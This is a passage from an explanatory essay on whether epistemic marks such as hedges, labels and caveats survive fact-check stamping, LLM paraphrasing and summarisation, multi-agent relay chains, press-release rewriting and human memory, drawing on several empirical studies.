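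The second study used a clearer mark, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture, and 1,568 social media users said which headlines they would consider sharing. When no headlines were stamped, participants would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When three quarters of the false headlines were stamped, participants would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones but 36.2% of the unstamped false ones. The clearer mark came with a larger implied truth effect, as you would expect if readers had more confidence in the marking.

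On balance, the stamps reduced willingness to share false headlines, to about 21%. If both effects stayed the same size, the stamps would have to cover about a third of the false headlines to avoid increasing the sharing of false headlines overall. The threshold may be lower, because a reader who rarely sees a stamp has less reason to infer anything from its absence.

The participants also had good reason to make this inference. The researchers had told them that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, and that unstamped headlines were either unchecked or true. Of the 20 unstamped headlines, 16 were true. Readers of a chatbot's answer would rarely know how many claims the system had checked or how many errors it usually missed.

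Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy. A third group saw "FALSE" on three quarters of the false headlines and "TRUE" on three quarters of the true ones, which made it clear that nobody had checked the rest. The implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, and people were still much less willing to share the headlines marked "FALSE".

A chatbot could likewise mark the claims it has found good evidence for. Suppose it adds an "Established" label to 50 of the 75 unmarked claims in the report with 100 claims, and only 2 of those 50 are speculative. The remaining 25 claims include the other 10 speculative ones, or 40%, so readers now have reason to be cautious about a claim with no label.

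Those invented figures apply only if the system can tell well-supported claims from the rest. In the experiment, the stamps were based on verdicts from the fact-checking website Snopes. A chatbot that labels a claim "Established" just because it is confident has not checked it, and the label would make its most confident mistakes even more convincing.

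## Do the marks survive memory, summary and rewriting?

People forget, quote and summarise what they read, so a mark has to last beyond the first reading. Suppose the resident copies the claim about the golf course into an email, a neighbour asks another chatbot to summarise the email, and a local reporter works from the summary. If the original reply put speculation in its own section, the resident copies "Most of it came from the new golf course" without the heading "Speculation". If the reply used inline hedges, she copies the words "may have come" with the sentence, but the chatbot or the reporter can drop them when paraphrasing.

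Headings therefore seem more likely to be lost when text is copied, and hedges when it is reworded. This is an inference from the form of the marks, and no experiment seems to have tested it by passing along the same claims in both forms. There is better evidence on how often hedges and caveats disappear.

### What AI rewriting does to a hedge

Belem and colleagues studied *certainty distortion*, a change in how certain a claim sounds when someone rewrites it with the aim of keeping its meaning. They define it as follows:

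δ = certainty of the rewritten text − certainty of the original

certainty distortion = share of texts for which δ is not zero

A positive δ means that the claim sounds more certain than in the original. The researchers had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two versions, without labels showing which was the original, and choose from five answers ranging from "clearly A" to "clearly B". It judged each pair once in each order, and contradictory answers counted as no change.

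Five models paraphrased 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. They also rewrote the scientific sentences for The New York Times and simplified the radiology sentences for patients. The table shows how often the certainty changed.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
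| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

When paraphrasing, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise a statement's certainty as to lower it. For example, one radiology report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature of an X-ray, and Qwen3 8B's paraphrase stated it as the cause. But GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B raised and lowered the certainty of scientific findings about equally often, and Llama lowered the certainty of radiology sentences more often than it raised it.

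The least certain sentences matter most for marking speculation. Four of the five models made 50–75% of the least certain scientific findings sound more certain. All but one also made 20–50% of the most certain findings sound less certain. Both changes make it harder for readers to tell strong claims from weak ones.

These figures include slight changes that many readers would not notice, and people often disagree about whether a change has occurred. When 129 people compared 240 of the pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. GPT-5.4 mini's judgments had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human view, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual's. The overall rates are therefore more trustworthy than the judgment on any one sentence. As a rough benchmark, the same method found changed certainty in 23.9% of news versions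 written by people, though those writers were not following the same instructions.

Using a larger model helped only sometimes. On the news task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of sentences, compared with 74.8% for Haiku, but the full-size GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than the nano version. In a less thoroughly validated test on 500 whole abstracts, the five original models changed the certainty of 15–25% of the claims, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it.

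### Asking for accuracy

Belem and colleagues also tried prompts that told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty. These instructions reduced distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases of science and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The instruction about certainty removed most of the bias towards stronger claims, but about 40% of the rewritten sentences still differed in certainty from the original. The remaining errors go in both directions, which is better than systematic exaggeration but still blurs the line between fact and speculation.

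A more general request for accuracy can backfire. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models, the newest from early 2025. They looked for summaries that broadened the original conclusions by dropping a limit on who or what a finding covered, moving a result from the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation. For example, one abstract reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

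Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The summaries contained them far more often, and telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies usually made them even more common.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

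For 100 full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in summaries that specialists wrote for doctors. However, Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether other evidence justified the broader conclusions, and it probably did for some of them.

Many of the broadened claims still contained hedges such as "may" or "suggests", so counting surviving hedges can miss a loss of accuracy. If a study finds that fertiliser may have caused blooms in three shallow lakes, "Fertiliser may cause blooms in lakes" keeps the "may" but makes a much broader claim.

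One possible cause is that models interpret unqualified general claims more broadly than authors intend. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compares how lay people, scientists and two leading models interpret such claims, and suggests that the models may do this.

One technical remedy, lowering the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are), had different results in the two studies. Setting it to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% in Peters and Chin-Yee's data, but the most predictable setting increased certainty distortion in Belem and colleagues' tests. The studies used different models and tasks. Peters and Chin-Yee also measured how broad a claim was, while Belem and colleagues measured how certain it sounded, so a setting that helps with one may not help with the other.

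### Qualifications in a part nobody reads

A summary can also omit doubts because its writer never saw them. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, the one model it tested usually interpreted a paper's main result as stronger after reading the abstract than after reading the discussion. As described earlier, Singha Roy and colleagues found that AI research agents rarely open the documents they cite and mostly rely on search excerpts.

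Any format that keeps doubts apart from claims can lose the doubts when only part of a report is retrieved. If a long report had its conclusions at the top and its uncertainties at the end, an agent that retrieved only the top would pass on the conclusions without the uncertainties. A search tool that cuts the report into short passages could even separate a "Speculation" heading from the claims below it. Repeating the label on every claim would reduce that risk, but it would make the report more tedious to read.

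### A hundred AI systems in a row

Text increasingly passes through several AI systems before a person reads it, and repeated rewriting can further distort how certain it sounds. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased the same radiology sentences, the share that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. Later rounds added less on average than the first. If each round had raised the certainty of a fifth of the sentences not yet affected, and none had changed back, the share would have reached 67%. For scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round.

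Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains. A copy of Gemini 3.0 Flash received a text, shared "the important parts" with the next copy, and so on for 100 steps. The researchers tracked 26 details in one text, a 195-word news story about library renovations. About nine survived on average, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived. Hedged statements, such as a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase", had a half-life of one step.

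The researchers tracked only two hedged statements, and telling a model to share the important parts encourages it to cut. Their second test gives better evidence about certainty. They wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and scored them from 0 to 10. The versions began 4.8 points apart and ended 0.6 points apart, all close to 4.4, as the tentative ones became firmer and the confident ones softer.

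A chain like this would make a guess and an established fact sound almost equally certain. But each text had a single tone throughout, so the test does not show whether a model would also even out how certain different claims sound within one text.

The chains also altered structure. A text about data privacy presented three perspectives in ordinary paragraphs. After 100 steps, fewer than one of the three remained on average, and the models had added numbered or bulleted lists. Ghafouri and Ferrara did not test labels such as "Speculation", but a model that reorganises a text this freely might not keep them.

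Readers had trouble detecting the damage. In follow-up experiments with about 200 people per topic, those who read the final versions found them more credible and polished than the originals but remembered the facts less accurately.

### When the next reader is a program

AI systems also pass each other search queries, database entries and commands, which often have no room for a hedge. Suppose a chatbot fills in the county's pollution form for the resident and enters its guess, "golf course", under "Source". The next system cannot tell that the entry was a guess. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, describe this as turning a fragile decision into something that looks valid. They report that every model they tested was less overconfident when it received a signal of uncertainty along with the decision.

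Structural markers may last better than inline hedges because software can copy a separate field for epistemic status exactly, whereas a "may" has to survive each rewording. But the field must stay attached to the right claim. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warns that an uncertainty value can survive a transfer but lose its link to what it qualifies. The county would then receive a score of 30% without knowing whether it applied to the golf course or to the whole report.

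Even a correctly attached score leaves out the reasons for doubt. *LProp* (2026) points out that a confidence score alone does not convey the alternatives a later system would need to revise a judgement. An official who sees "golf course, 30%" doesn't learn that a leaking sewer is another possibility. A short explanation would help, but the next system might well summarise it.

### From press release to newspaper

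Journalists were rewriting other people's claims long before AI systems were. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, compared 996 press releases with 1,250 resulting news stories, looking for caveats about health advice and causal claims.

| Type of caveat | In the news when the press release had one | In the news when it did not |
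|---|---|---|
| About advice | 47% | 8.5% |
| About a causal claim | 46% | 10% |

For advice, the odds that a news story included a caveat were about 9.5 times higher when the press release contained one. For causal claims, the paper gives both 9.5 and 7.6, and the percentages in the table fit the lower figure. Either way, journalists do not routinely strip out caveats, although many press officers fear they do. But more than half of the stories based on a release with a caveat lacked one. Only about one release in seven had a caveat, and the researchers note that journalists might ignore caveats more often if they became common.

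Press releases with caveats may also differ in other ways from those without, so Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine British press offices. Before publication, they suggested matching the headline and main claims of some releases to the evidence, using "may" or "is linked to" when a study showed only a correlation. For others, they suggested adding a sentence about whether the study could show cause and effect. Some releases received both suggestions, and a control group received only a trivial change of wording.

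The trial did not settle the question, because the groups ended up too similar. Press offices accepted 59% of the suggested sentences, and some releases in the other groups already had such a sentence. About 40% of the releases meant to include the sentence did, compared with 17% of the rest. It appeared in 15% of news stories from the first group and 10% from the second, but the difference was not significant. Matching the release's headline to the evidence had a small but significant effect on news headlines (56% matched the evidence, against 52%).

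Adams and colleagues also compared releases by what they actually contained, which gives clearer results but loses the benefit of randomisation. These figures are for studies that showed only a correlation.

| Mark in the press release | In the news when the release had it | In the news when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious wording in the headline | 56% | 23% |
| Cautious wording in the main claim | 64% | 34% |
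| Separate sentence about cause and effect | 20% | 1% |

The trial is some of the most relevant evidence on whether marks last longer inside a claim or beside it. Cautious wording reached the news about three times as often as a caveat in a separate sentence, partly because many journalists wrote "linked to" even when the release did not. Compared with releases that lacked the mark, cautious wording in the main claim was associated with a rise of 30 percentage points in how often the mark appeared in the news, and a separate caveat with a rise of 19. A caveat also takes up a whole sentence while a hedge takes up one word, so a journalist short of space has more reason to cut the caveat. The trial did not include headings or labels, which might survive better or worse than either.

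Journalists also almost never added the explicit caveat when it was missing (bottom row). Similarly, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found causal overstatements in 69% of news stories based on overstated press releases and 16% of those based on more careful ones. So if a chatbot leaves its guess about the golf course unmarked, later writers are unlikely to add a caveat.

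### What readers remember

Marks preserved in an exact copy of a text no longer help a reader who has put it away and forgotten them. Psychologists have mostly studied this forgetting with statements marked as true or false.

In experiments published in 1993, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues gave people crime reports in which false statements appeared in red. Some readers also had to watch for a particular digit on the screen. When the false statements made the crime sound worse, these distracted readers proposed longer prison sentences, although they knew what the red text meant. Gilbert argued that people believe a statement as they understand it and must make a further effort to reject it. On that view, a coloured highlight could fail whenever a reader is distracted.

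In 2005, Uri Hasson and colleagues challenged this account, arguing that much of the evidence came from statements that are uninformative when false. For example, Gilbert's group had earlier taught people invented definitions of foreign words, and knowing that a word does not mean "star" gives you almost nothing to remember. When Hasson's group used statements that were informative even when false, distraction did not make people treat them as true.

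In 2005, Ian Skurnik and colleagues reported that older adults told repeatedly that a health claim was false were more likely to remember it as true three days later than those told once. Repetition had made the claim familiar, and they had forgotten the warning. Later researchers have mostly not found that repeated warnings backfire this way, though people do forget corrections over time.

Repetition makes claims more believable. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that people rate statements they have seen before as about 0.37 standard deviations truer than new ones. The effect depended on what people learned about the statement when they first saw it.

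| Cue at first reading | Effect of repetition on perceived truth |
|---|---|
| None | +0.43 |
| Statement marked as true | +0.70 |
| Statement marked as false | −0.18 |

On average, people who had learned that a statement was false later rated it as less true than one they hadn't seen before. This is evidence against the idea that warning people about a false statement generally makes them more likely to believe it later, although many of the studies tested people on the same day.

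Ye and colleagues also compared kinds of "false" cue. Qualifiers such as "it is unlikely that" significantly reduced the effect of repetition, while labels had no reliable influence. This favours inline marks, but the comparison rests on seven results for qualifiers and five for labels, and the researchers advise caution. The wording of the label may also matter. In earlier work they describe, the label "disputed by third-party fact-checkers" did little to weaken the effect, but an explicit "false" eliminated it.

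A "Speculation" label is closer in meaning to "disputed" than to "false", so it may be harder to remember. The resident needs to remember that nobody has tested the golf-course claim, not that it is unlikely. These studies did not ask people to remember that a claim was untested.

Judging a claim while reading it may help readers as much as the mark does. When people judged whether statements were true as they first read them, repetition later raised perceived truth by only 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 when they just read the statements. Ye and colleagues add that this protection seems to wear off after about two days. The resident who considers the evidence against the golf course on Monday may still find the accusation more convincing by the weekend, just because she has heard it before.
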